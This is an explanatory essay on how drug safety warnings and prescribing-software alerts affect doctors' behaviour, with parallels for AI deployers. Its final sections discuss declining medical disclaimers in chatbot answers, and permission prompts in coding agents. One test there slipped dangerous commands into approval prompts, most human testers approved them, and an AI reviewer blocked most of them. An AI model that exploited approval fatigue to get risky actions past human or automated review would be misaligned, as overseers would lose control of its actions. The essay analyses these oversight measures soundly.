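Fluoroquinolones are antibiotics that can cause lasting nerve damage, among other harms. The FDA warned about nerve damage in 2013, and in 2016 it advised against using them for most cases of sinusitis, bronchitis and simple urinary infections. *Association of Fluoroquinolone Prescribing Rates With Black Box Warnings* (Sankar, Swanson and colleagues, 2021) examined 2.7 million visits for those three conditions by patients on Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for people over 65.

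The share of visits that led to a fluoroquinolone prescription fell from 7.4% between the 2013 and 2016 warnings to 5.4% after the second, a 27% drop. But prescribing had already been falling by 0.18 percentage points a month before the 2013 warning, perhaps because of an earlier boxed warning in 2008 and campaigns against overuse of antibiotics. After allowing for the trend, Sankar and colleagues found an immediate drop of 0.77 points in 2016, about a tenth of the 7.4% rate. They also found that the monthly decline slowed after each warning.

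This does not show that the warnings kept prescribing up. The rate could not have kept falling by 0.18 points a month from 7.4%, because it would have reached zero in about three and a half years, and some patients have no good alternative. Any steep decline eventually flattens, so a straight line drawn through its early part will make later prescribing look too high. Other interrupted time series of drugs already in steep decline have the same weakness.

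Sankar and colleagues had no region without the warnings for comparison and did not claim to have measured a causal effect. *Fluoroquinolone prescribing to older adults following FDA boxed warnings*, a later analysis of Medicare data from 2013 to 2023, used another group of antibiotics, the macrolides, as the control. Prescribing of both groups was falling before 2016 and fell more slowly afterwards. The difference between the changes in trend was +2.08 prescriptions per 1,000 patients, with an interval from −4.91 to +9.08, so the warnings had no detectable effect on fluoroquinolone prescribing relative to macrolides.

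That is the strongest evidence against an effect of the 2016 warning, but macrolides are an imperfect comparison because one of them, azithromycin, had its own FDA advisory on heart rhythm in March 2013. Morrow and colleagues found that azithromycin prescriptions were 16.5% below projection over the following year. The Medicare rates also cover all of a doctor's older patients, whereas the FDA's advice concerned three conditions, so a real cut in prescriptions for sinusitis could go undetected.

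Another way to avoid the problem of early publicity is to study what happens when a regulator removes a warning. In 2011 the FDA dropped both the boxed warning about liver damage and the requirement for regular liver tests for ambrisentan, a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs. *Removing the FDA's Boxed Hepatotoxicity Warning and Liver Function Testing Requirement* reports that ambrisentan use then rose and liver testing fell, with a similar drug, bosentan, as the control. Because the FDA dropped both at once, the study can't separate their effects.

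### Where the prescriptions went

When doctors stop prescribing one drug, most patients still need treatment. Weatherburn and colleagues found that prescribing of substitutes rose by an average of 28% after British warnings. Whether patients ended up safer depends on which substitutes they received.

In *Impact of safety warnings for fluoroquinolones on prescribing behaviour*, Georgi, Tesch and colleagues (2020) tracked such switches in the German state of Saxony, using 184,134 first prescriptions for pneumonia, sinusitis and bronchitis. They used a program to find the points where the prescribing trend changed, then compared those points with the dates of three warning letters, rather than assuming that prescribing changed on those dates.

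The first letter, in February 2008, described liver damage and severe skin reactions from moxifloxacin, a fluoroquinolone, without restricting its use. The prescribing trend then shifted downwards, and the share of pneumonia patients who received the drug fell from 28.8% in 2006 and 2007 to 12.6% in 2009 and 2010. A second letter, in January 2009, restricted the drug's use, but the trend did not shift again. Georgi and colleagues suggest that this letter came too soon after the first and contained little new information about side effects. A third letter, in September 2012, restricted the use of a related drug, levofloxacin, and prescriptions for it fell by between 14% and 31%, depending on the illness.

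The letter that gave information appeared to work better than the one that gave instructions, the reverse of the British pattern, but the first letter's apparent effect probably includes some of the effect of a separate restriction on moxifloxacin. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, announced that restriction in July 2008, between the first two letters, and the comparison of 2006–07 with 2009–10 covers all three events.

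Among pneumonia patients, moxifloxacin's share dropped by 16 percentage points. The penicillin combinations that German guidelines recommended as the first choice gained only about 4 points, while cefuroxime, which the guidelines listed as an alternative, gained 8. Many patients moved to levofloxacin, a close relative of moxifloxacin, which gained between 5 and 6 points and which regulators also restricted four years later. None of the letters named a better choice, and Georgi and colleagues argue that every warning should.

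Italian rheumatologists made a similar change with JAK inhibitors, a family of arthritis drugs. The EMA warned about one of them, tofacitinib, in November 2019 and again in March 2021, over the risk of blood clots, heart attacks and cancer. Paroli, Becciolini and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of Safety Warnings on the Prescribing Attitude of JAK Inhibitors*, counted patients who started any drug in the family at 29 specialist centres. The number fell 32%, from 343 before the first warning to 233 between the warnings, then partly recovered to 288 after the second.

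New prescriptions for tofacitinib fell from 115 in the first group to 65 in the second and 33 in the last. Those for baricitinib, which was not named in the warnings, also fell, from 227 to 147 to 104. Two newer drugs, upadacitinib and filgotinib, rose from 0.3% of the first group to 52% of the last. Doctors seem to have regarded the older drugs as risky and the newer ones as safe. In November 2022 the EMA extended its warning to the whole family of drugs, including the newer ones.

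This is the weakest of the studies, because it has no trend line and no control. Upadacitinib only became widely available after the first period, and filgotinib arrived in the third, so some doctors would have switched to them without any warning. The paper's dates are also inconsistent. In the abstract, the three periods are four months each, but in the methods section the last two run well over a year. The raw counts are comparable only if the abstract is right. The fall in tofacitinib is too large for these problems to explain, but they may explain the 32% fall for the whole family.

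### Whether the right patients stopped

Most of the studies above report only total prescriptions, or totals for broad groups, so we can't tell from them whether doctors stopped the drug for the patients at serious risk. Suppose 1,000 patients take a drug, a newly found risk is serious for 60 of them, and prescriptions fall by 6% after a warning. If doctors stopped the drug for exactly those 60, the warning worked perfectly. If they stopped it for 60 patients at random, only about 4 of the patients at serious risk came off it, and 56 others lost a useful treatment.

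In the mirabegron study, only 1.8% of 7,408 English practices cut prescribing immediately after the letter and 1.9% increased it, which looks like random variation. But the letter ruled out the drug only for people with severe uncontrolled high blood pressure, and the data did not identify those patients. Practices that took all of them off the drug might therefore have looked no different from practices that never opened the letter.

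Studies that link prescriptions to diagnoses show little sign that prescribers cut back specifically for patients at higher risk. Two of the German letters mentioned heart rhythm disturbances, but Georgi and colleagues found no significant drop in fluoroquinolone prescribing for patients who already had one. The group was too small to rule out a modest change. In the Italian data, the share of new JAK inhibitor patients with a record of cancer fell from 6.4% to 2.1% (about five people) after the first warning, then rose to 5.2% after the second. The share with a history of major heart problems was 5.2% before the warnings and 6.6% at the end. Montelukast use declined in every age group and severity level that Shanmugam and colleagues checked, which they took as a sign that the FDA may struggle to direct a warning at particular patients. They did not analyze patients with a history of mental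 illness separately.

More recently, de Vries, Denig and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies of warning letters, taking into account which patients the letters targeted, and found that their impact was mixed (*Mixed Impact of Direct Healthcare Professional Communications*).

Prescription data also leave out other ways a doctor might respond to a warning, such as explaining the danger to a patient or asking them to report early symptoms. They can't show whether the doctor read the warning or heard of it from a pharmacist, or whether fewer people came to harm, which is the outcome regulators care about. Weatherburn and colleagues could re-analyse only seven health outcomes. In the year after a warning, the harms that regulators hoped to prevent fell by an average of 10%, while unintended ones, such as abortions after a scare about contraceptive pills, rose by 7%.

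## When drug warnings had unintended effects

A drug warning does more harm than good if the patients who stop taking the drug lose more in benefits than they gain in safety. *Unintended Effects of Communicating About Drug Safety Issues* (2019) reviewed 26 studies and found that the most common unintended effect of drug safety messages was that fewer people took the drug. Another was spillover to people the warning didn't apply to. The review included only studies that reported probable unintended effects, so it can't show how often warnings have such effects. Three American cases have enough data to examine closely: antidepressants for young people, the stop-smoking drug varenicline, and hormone therapy for menopause.

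### Antidepressants for young people

In October 2003 the FDA advised that antidepressants might make some children and teenagers more likely to think about or attempt suicide. *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) describes how a panel of suicide experts then reclassified the reports from 23 trials without knowing which patients had taken a drug. Suicidal thoughts or behaviour were nearly twice as common among young people on the drugs as among those on a placebo. Nobody in the trials died by suicide, though most of the trials had excluded patients who were already suicidal. The FDA ordered a boxed warning in October 2004, effective January 2005, and extended it to adults up to age 24 in May 2007.

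The FDA wanted doctors to monitor these patients more closely, not to stop treating them. A patient who gets worse soon after starting an antidepressant may be reacting to the drug, but a doctor who mistakenly thinks the drug isn't working may raise the dose.

In *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*, Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024) found 34 studies of outcomes after the warnings and kept the 11 that met their design criteria for limiting bias. Only one of the 11 measured how doctors monitored patients. According to the American Pharmacists Association's *The potential danger of unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, doctors in that study followed the FDA's recommended schedule of contacts with fewer than 5% of young patients, the same as before the warnings.

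Instead, doctor visits for depression and diagnoses of it fell by 20% to 45%, and antidepressant use fell by 20% to 50%, according to a news report on the review, HMP Global Learning Network's *Increase in Suicidality Associated With FDA Black Box Warning Implementation*. Suicides increased, and so did poisonings with psychotropic drugs (those that act on the mind), which some researchers use as a stand-in for suicide attempts. The pharmacists' summary lists 35 findings of unintended or adverse outcomes, eight neutral findings, and none that the FDA would have wanted. This tally is weaker evidence against the warning than it looks, because one study can supply several findings and only one study looked for the outcome the FDA wanted.

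*Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014), which Soumerai also co-wrote, measured the size of the changes using records from 11 American health plans covering about 7.5 million people. Its interrupted time series compared trends from 2000 to 2003 with figures for the end of 2006, excluding the period when the FDA was issuing its warnings.

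| Age | Antidepressant use | Psychotropic drug poisonings | Suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–17 | −31.0% | +21.7% | No change |
| 18–29 | −24.3% | +33.7% | No change |
| 30–64 | −14.5% | +5.2% (could be chance) | No change |

The falls among adults look like spillover, since the warnings covered only children and adolescents until May 2007, but reduced marketing could also explain them. *In Defense of the Boxed Warning* (*Regulation*, 2026), by Marc Stone, Andrew Mosholder and Tarek Hammad, points out that popular antidepressants were losing patent protection and that manufacturers cut promotional spending by about 35% between 2004 and 2006. Two of the three had worked on the FDA's analysis of the adult trials. If reduced marketing explains the entire fall among older adults, and affected teenagers equally, the warnings and the publicity around them account for about half of the 31% fall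 among teenagers, which is still a large effect for a drug warning.

### Whether more young people died

Some critics of the warning think it caused deaths. Khan, Arora and Prasad, in Regulation's *A Tragic Unintended Consequence* (2026), call for the FDA to remove it and cite an estimate of 2,365 extra suicides among adolescents and 3,593 among young adults from 2005 to 2010. The estimate comes from an interrupted time series of American death certificates. The adolescent suicide rate had fallen from 6.4 per 100,000 in 1990 to 4.2 in 2002, and the estimate compares later deaths with a continuation of that decline.

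This projection has the same weakness as the one for fluoroquinolones. The line falls by 0.18 a year to about 2.8 by 2010. If suicides had levelled off at 4.2, the method would have counted the whole gap between 4.2 and the line as excess deaths.

Plöderl and Hengartner (2021), in *Effect of the FDA Black Box Suicidality Warnings for Antidepressants*, used several statistical programs to search for turning points in American suicide rates from 1981 to 2019, without assuming that the trend changed when the FDA acted. None of the programs found a turning point that matched the warnings. Rates that had been falling began to rise between 2007 and 2009 for adolescents, several years after the first warning, and between 1999 and 2001 for young adults, before any warning. Plöderl and Hengartner accept that the warnings may have had an effect too small to distinguish from year-to-year variation.

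Stone and colleagues similarly note that antidepressant prescribing to young people fell by about 20% between early 2005 and the end of 2007, while suicides among 15- to 19-year-olds fell by 30% for girls and 13% for boys. The steep rise in suicides among girls began in 2013 or 2014, when doctors were prescribing antidepressants to more young people than before the warning.

The poisoning figures are weak evidence too. Lu and colleagues report that poisonings with psychotropic drugs capture only about 38% of suicide attempts, and that about a fifth of the poisonings are not attempts. Spielmans and colleagues add that two researchers whose work Lu cited to justify the measure later objected to this use of it. The increase was roughly 77 additional poisonings among 2.5 million young people.

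Soumerai and his co-authors had already answered some of the critics in 2021. *Black Box Warning Did Not Cause Increased Suicides*, a letter by Spielmans and Parry (2021), had argued that treatment barely declined, since the fall among adolescents was less than one percentage point. *Response to "Black Box Warning Did Not Cause Increased Suicides"*, by Soumerai, Penfold and colleagues, replied that so few adolescents had been taking antidepressants that this was a drop of nearly a third. Lu's figures support this, with use at about 1.5% against a projected 2.2%. The reply also objected that the critics relied on studies with too little data from before the warnings, including one with only three monthly readings. It added that diagnoses, psychotherapy, prescriptions and suicidal behaviour all shifted at nearly the same time in several sets of data, which would be hard to explain as coincidence.

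This is a good defence of the findings on treatment, which changed abruptly. It is less convincing on deaths, because the critics' main complaint is that suicides did not rise when treatment fell. In Regulation's *Barriers to Care Remain* (2026), Khan and his co-authors concede that cause is hard to establish, and suggest that warnings take time to work because pharmacies first use up stock with old labels. But doctors cut prescribing quickly, so the wait for new labels can't explain why suicides rose only several years later.

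The warning and its publicity very probably reduced treatment for depression. There is no proof that they also caused suicides, and most of the evidence on timing suggests they did not. It is also unclear how much the lost treatment mattered, since only two antidepressants have FDA approval for depression in children and adolescents, and the average benefit in this age group is small.

### Varenicline and the smokers who did not quit

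Varenicline is an easier case to judge because a large trial later contradicted the warning. The FDA approved the drug in May 2006. It issued its first notice about suicidal thoughts and erratic behaviour among users in November 2007, followed by a public health advisory in February 2008 and a boxed warning in July 2009. The EAGLES trial, published in 2016, found no significant increase in psychiatric side effects compared with nicotine replacement or placebo, and the FDA removed the boxed warning that December.

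Desai, Good and colleagues (2019), in *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use*, counted the patients who received varenicline each quarter from the US Veterans Health Administration. The number fell 68.7%, from 32,581 in early 2008 to 10,182 a year later, and was 5,990 by early 2014. In Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, prescriptions fell 38.0% in the year after the advisory.

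Many of these smokers probably got other help. The number of VHA patients on nicotine replacement rose by about 17,900 a quarter over the same year, against a fall of about 22,400 for varenicline, so as many as four in five could have switched. But varenicline works better. Desai and colleagues estimated the cost of the switch as follows:

1. Assume that use would have stayed at its 2008 level until 2016. On that basis, another 411,712 patients would have received varenicline.
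2. Assume that varenicline helps about 5 more people in every 100 to quit for good than nicotine replacement does. About 20,500 people who would have quit therefore went on smoking.
3. Apply the difference in death rates between people who quit and people who did not in a separate smoking programme. This gives 454 deaths.

Desai and colleagues think the estimate is probably conservative, because varenicline use was still rising in early 2008. It could also be too high, since a new drug's early popularity sometimes fades even without a safety warning. The number of smokers who failed to quit is more believable than the number of deaths, which depends on mortality figures from different patients. A British study that followed users of varenicline and nicotine replacement for two years found no difference in deaths between the groups, but two years is a short time to see the benefits of quitting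 smoking.

The FDA's messages were only part of the reason use fell so far among veterans. The *Washington Times* ran a series of reports, and in 2008 a congressional committee held a hearing with a title that referred to varenicline as a "suicide-inducing drug". The VHA then required its staff to assess each patient's risk of suicide before prescribing varenicline and again during treatment. These checks were roughly what a regulator would hope for, yet use fell far more in the VHA than in Medicaid. Desai and colleagues could not separate the effect of the checks from that of the warnings and the publicity, but the extra work gave staff a good reason to offer nicotine patches instead.

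Varenicline use recovered slowly. At the end of 2018, two years after the FDA removed the boxed warning, 18,909 VHA patients a quarter were taking the drug, 42% below the peak.

### Hormone therapy for menopause

Hormone therapy relieves hot flushes and other symptoms of menopause, and in the 1990s many American women also took it in the hope of preventing heart disease. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a study of more than 26,000 women, linked hormone pills to higher rates of stroke, blood clots and breast cancer. Prescriptions were already falling sharply when the FDA added a boxed warning in 2003. Use among women past menopause fell from about 27% in 1999 to under 5% in 2020, according to *Hormone Therapy Use Nearly Doubled Since 2017* (Bartelt, Edwards and colleagues, 2026).

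The warning may still have helped to keep use low. Steven Fleischman, president of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, said that patients could listen to 30 minutes of advice and then "just get scared" on seeing the warning at the pharmacy (Perrone, 2025, *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs*). The FDA wrote the boxed warning for prescribers, but patients also saw it, without the explanation a prescriber would give.

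Much of the drop in use was probably spillover. The women in the 2002 study were older than most women who start hormone therapy. A September 2025 reanalysis of its data found that oestrogen-based drugs did not raise the risk of heart problems for women in their 50s but did for women in their 70s. The same boxed warning went on vaginal creams, which deliver much lower doses of hormones than pills. A 52-year-old with hot flushes, or a woman who needed only a cream, therefore got a warning based largely on what pills did to older women.

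On 10 November 2025 the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the statements about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from the boxed warning on menopausal hormone therapy. The information stays lower down on the label, and the box keeps one warning, about cancer of the womb lining in women who have not had a hysterectomy and take oestrogen alone. Some experts criticised the process because the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, had consulted an invited panel in July instead of a standing advisory committee. Most of the panel's members already favoured hormone therapy. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA approves labeling changes for six menopausal hormone therapy products*, reported the first revised labels on 12 February 2026. By then 29 companies had proposed changes.

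Prescriptions have gone up since. Truveta's *Estrogen-based hormone replacement therapy use is rising* (2026), an analysis of American health records, found that 19.7 of every 1,000 women had an oestrogen prescription in July 2025 and 23.5 in February 2026, an increase of 19.1%. There are several reasons not to credit this increase to the removal of the warning.

Use of hormone therapy was already climbing before the announcement. Bartelt and colleagues, whose records cover 163 million women, found that it stayed near 1.8% or 1.9% through 2022, then rose steeply to 3.6% in April 2026. At the average pace since 2022, use would grow by about 12% every seven months, which is most of Truveta's 19%. This comparison is rough, because the two sets of records count slightly different things and the average includes the months after the announcement. It suggests that the removal may have added some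 growth but was not the main cause.

The dates don't fit well either. Truveta's seven-month period began in July, with the panel meeting, and ended the month the FDA approved the first new labels, so products still had their old labels for nearly all of that time. News of the decision could have changed minds before the new labels appeared, but so could the celebrities and doctors who had been talking about menopause in books and interviews for several years.

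The FDA lifted the warning from pills as well as patches and creams. Between July and February, pharmacies dispensed 26.1% more patches and 15.2% more vaginal creams, but 9.0% fewer pills. Women and their doctors seem to have been moving towards forms they thought safer, a change that was under way long before November.

### What the equivalent would be for a deployer

In each case, people stopped or never started a drug that many of them could have taken while managing the risk. Doctors could have called young patients in their first weeks on an antidepressant, monitored the mood of smokers on varenicline, or prescribed hormones to women in their 50s but not to women in their 70s. Avoiding the drug took less work, as it did when the FDA asked doctors for extra laboratory tests. Harm from avoiding a drug is also harder to see than harm from taking it. A suicide by a patient on varenicline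 may lead to an inquiry, but nobody investigates why a smoker who was never offered the drug died of lung cancer.

Deployers face a similar choice. Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to write up consultations, and the provider discloses that the model sometimes invents sentences during long silences. The hospital could cut the silences from the recordings and have doctors check the notes, or it could scrap the tool and have doctors go back to typing. If the tool makes a serious error in 1% of notes and tired doctors make one in 2%, scrapping it would double the number of serious errors. Spillover would occur if the hospital also withdrew its appointment-booking assistant, which handles no recordings and doesn't have the fault.

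In the varenicline case, the VHA was like a deployer because it received a warning from outside and set rules for its own staff. The hospital's checks might similarly put doctors off the tool, and some might paste their notes into a consumer chatbot that the hospital doesn't control.

Dropping a model could also mean moving to a worse-documented one. The FDA put its suicide warning on all antidepressants, including bupropion, although its own analysis had found no cases of suicidal thoughts in bupropion trials, according to Khan and his co-authors. The policy may have been unfair to bupropion's manufacturer, but it meant that no antidepressant looked safer merely because its manufacturer had disclosed less. AI providers, however, write their own disclosures. A hospital that leaves a provider for admitting that its model invents sentences may choose one that has the same problem but hasn't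 disclosed it, much as German doctors replaced one risky fluoroquinolone with another. If enough customers did this, providers would learn to disclose less.

Dropping a product is sometimes the right response to a warning. Researchers could call the fall in antidepressant treatment unintended because the FDA had said it wanted more monitoring. But a system card often reports a weakness without saying what customers should do about it, as with the prompt-injection scores for GPT-6 Astra. If a deployer dropped Astra after reading those scores, a researcher would have no stated aim to judge the decision against.

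## Warning fatigue

A doctor may get one or two letters about a drug's newly found risk, but prescribing software shows alerts all day, and doctors dismiss most of them. The software records each click, so researchers know far more about ignored pop-ups than about unread labels. Coding tools that ask users to approve commands now produce similar records, which allows a fairly direct comparison between medicine and AI.

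### What the software records

When a doctor enters an order, prescribing software checks it against the patient's record and a database of known dangers, such as allergies and drug interactions. If it finds a match, it shows an alert. Most alerts interrupt the doctor, who must either change the order or override the alert, often after choosing a reason from a list.

Override rates don't show whether doctors followed a warning's advice, because alert logs record the doctor's click but not what the doctor did next. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted 7,098 interaction alerts in a year at a Saudi hospital, of which doctors overrode 92.2%. The most common reasons given were "will monitor as recommended" (33%) and "will adjust the dose as recommended" (27.1%). A doctor who then did either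 had followed the advice, but the alert was still logged as overridden. A doctor who clicked the first reason on the list just to close the window would have left an identical entry.

### How often doctors override alerts

O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) give the newest pooled override rate for drug interaction alerts in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, a review of 44 studies. The rate was 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%), and individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier review of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found a rate of 90%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covered more kinds of alert and found average override rates from 46.2%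 to 96.2%.

Doctors override roughly eight or nine in ten drug interaction alerts, though the rate varies widely between hospitals. Alerts can still be useful when most are overridden. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, reports that almost all found better prescribing after a hospital introduced an alert. The few alerts that doctors heed may be enough to produce that result, although researchers may also be more likely to write up alerts that worked.

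### Overrides that are correct

Many overrides are medically sound. The doctor may know that the patient has taken the two drugs together for years, or may already be doing the blood tests that the alert recommends. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* reports that only one alert in eleven justified any action before the patient's next regular visit. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts in the "very severe" category. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides there recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. Nearly half of the alerts concerned one combination of two kinds of blood thinner.

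An override rate can therefore be a misleading measure of safety. Suppose a hospital's software raises 1,100 alerts, of which 100 are important. Doctors who act on exactly those 100 have an override rate of about 91% and make no mistakes. Doctors who act on one alert in five at random have a better-looking rate of 80% but miss about 80 of the 100 important alerts.

To measure harm, someone has to read the patients' records and judge each override. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that assessors judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. For allergy alerts, the share was at least 63.4% in every study. For drug interaction alerts, it ranged from 0% to 95%, which may reflect differences in assessors' criteria as well as differences between doctors. Five of the 23 studies also examined injuries from drugs, and all five linked inappropriate overrides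 to more injuries.

*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only three reported whether overrides were appropriate and only one defined alert fatigue in a measurable way. Ray and colleagues also explain why a high override rate doesn't establish fatigue. A tired doctor should dismiss all kinds of alert at about the same rate. If doctors wrongly dismiss one kind much more than the others, they have probably misjudged that danger, or the alert explains it badly. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes.

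### Overload and repetition

There are two main explanations for why attention falls. Doctors may see so many alerts, most of them useless, that they don't have time to pick out the important ones. The remedy for this overload is to remove useless alerts. Doctors may also stop noticing a particular alert, even a useful one, because they see it every day. The remedy for that is to change how the alert looks or retire it after a while.

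Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both explanations using the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the software showed them about 1.27 million reminders (for example, about vaccinations and cancer screening) and 326,000 drug alerts.

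For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. A clinician who accepted 20% of reminders when there were three per visit would accept 14% at four and about 10% at five. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Seeing more patients made no difference, so general busyness doesn't explain the result. Drug alerts showed similar patterns, but clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so acceptance had little room to fall.

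Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders month by month to test whether acceptance starts high and then declines as reminders become familiar. Only the reminder for flu vaccination in people over 65 showed this pattern, and its acceptance probably declined because patients seen late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere.

The data favour overload, but not decisively. The 30% figure comes from comparing clinicians with one another, and those who received more reminders may have differed in other ways. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit also accepted more reminders, which overload does not explain well. Ancker and colleagues treated repeated reminders as a sign of useless alerts, but they are also repeated exposure to the same warning. When clinicians overrode the first reminder for a patient, they overrode 87.9% of the later ones. Many of these overrides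 could have a simpler explanation, since a doctor who has decided against a reminder has little reason to decide differently later.

The test also covered only six reminders, and these clinicians had already dismissed thousands of others. They may have treated a new reminder like the rest from its first day, leaving no early peak to detect. Ancker and colleagues do cite an experiment in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

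Alerts specific to the patient seem to stay effective for longer. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* concerns an alert that appears when a doctor orders an ibuprofen-type painkiller for a patient whose genes slow the drug's breakdown. Doctors accepted 63% of 2,361 such alerts. The rate was 60% in both 2020 and 2024, with no significant change in between. They accepted 40% of alerts for patients who had taken this kind of painkiller before, which implies about 96% for those who had not. Doctors who prescribed montelukast made a similar distinction between new and existing patients.

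### Sorting alerts by severity

If overload is the problem, doctors should respond better when software separates serious alerts from trivial ones. A system at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston did this. It blocked the most dangerous drug pairs, interrupted doctors and required a reason for prescribing those in the middle, and showed a note they could ignore for the mildest.

In May 2015 the hospital moved to a commercial system, which interrupted doctors for all three levels of alert and distinguished them only by colours, icons and labels. The alerts appeared together when the doctor signed the orders, and one click dismissed them all. Interrupting alerts rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders, and acceptance fell from 30.7% to 6.2%. Much of the fall must have come from the added minor alerts, which doctors were right to dismiss. But acceptance also fell for the same pairs of drugs.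 For warfarin with the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, it fell from 31.7% to 17.9%.

In March 2016 the hospital switched off the mildest alerts, which halved the number of interaction alerts. Acceptance of the most severe ones rose only from 9.1% to 12.7%, so alert volume explains a small part of the drop in acceptance. The later timing, the single click and the weaker separation between levels probably explain more, but the hospital changed all of these at once, so their effects can't be separated.

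An earlier change at the same hospital suggests that separating alerts into levels matters a good deal. The old system interrupted doctors for every alert. After the hospital introduced the three levels, acceptance of middle-level alerts rose from 10% to 29%, even though those alerts still interrupted doctors and required them to give a reason.

### The Strom trial

Hospitals can also make an alert harder to dismiss. In a study published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this on the interaction between warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which together make bleeding much more likely. Strom thought this was one of the few drug interactions that clearly mattered.

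A trial randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to one of two groups. In one, a pharmacist intervened as usual. In the other, the software blocked the order unless the clinician certified that the patient needed both drugs, using what Penn Medicine calls "a deliberately inconvenient method". The trial counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. By that measure, 57.2% of alerts succeeded in the blocked group and 13.5% in the pharmacist group.

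The university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months because four patients in the blocked group had received one of the drugs late, though none came to harm. The board had at first rejected the trial because it considered the block so obviously better that denying it to the other group would be unethical.

The block produced about 85 more successes than the usual practice would have, or roughly one delay for every 21 additional successes. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how many bleeds the block prevented, and the trial, with 342 alerts, was too small to measure that. Some of the successes may have been mistakes, since certain patients, such as some with HIV, need both drugs. The trial would also have counted a success if a clinician reordered the drug after half an hour. The result is still strong evidence that doctors can notice an alert and change course when ignoring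 it takes effort. It also shows that a hospital can't make every alert this hard to dismiss, because a block does the most harm when the software is wrong.

### Disclaimers in chatbot answers

Chatbots have been giving fewer medical warnings. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models from five companies 500 common medical questions, three times each, and searched the answers for a statement that the model was not a qualified medical professional. They did not count advice to see a doctor.

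| Year of the model's release | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 (one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

Sharma and colleagues ran all the tests between February and April 2025, so the table compares models of different ages, not the answers people received each year. Two of the four 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, gave no disclaimers, and the other two, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave them in about 2% of answers. Older models did not match their disclaimers to the danger of the topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on drug safety and interactions.

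The figures for medical images are less reliable. Sharma and colleagues give an average of 1.05% for 2025 models, but they also report rates of 26.0% to 68.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four models. Including it would raise the average to about 10%.

Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the question. The evidence on alerts supports adapting disclaimers much better than it supports putting one in every answer. A sentence that appears in every answer, right or wrong, doesn't help readers tell which answers to doubt. Their study involved no users, so it provides no evidence on whether people heeded the disclaimers or took more risks once they had gone.

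The decline also matters to deployers because Sharma and colleagues used the programming interface, as most deployers do. A deployer that relied on a model to warn patients would have lost most of those warnings by upgrading to a newer model, unless it added its own.

### Permission prompts in coding agents

The closest AI equivalent of a prescribing alert is the permission prompt. In its original default mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file on their computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

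Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a type of command.

The 97% approval rate has the same weakness as an override rate. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9%. Anthropic therefore ran the kind of test that most hospital studies lack. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

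That decline looks more like an effect of repetition than anything in Ancker's data does, since it happened within hours and with the same kind of prompt. Overload could also explain it. After 50 harmless prompts, a tester has good evidence that the next one will be harmless, so skimming it is reasonable. A test that varied both the total number of prompts and the share that were dangerous could separate the two explanations.

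Anthropic used these results to argue for replacing developer approval with a second AI system that reviews each action and blocks the risky ones. That system blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so developers on real projects may be more careful. Still, the testers missed so many dangerous commands that developers could be several times as careful and still approve a large share of them. The second system also blocks some harmless commands, a drawback similar to the four delayed prescriptions in Strom's trial. In its earlier post on auto mode, Anthropic put that rate at about 0.4% in real use.

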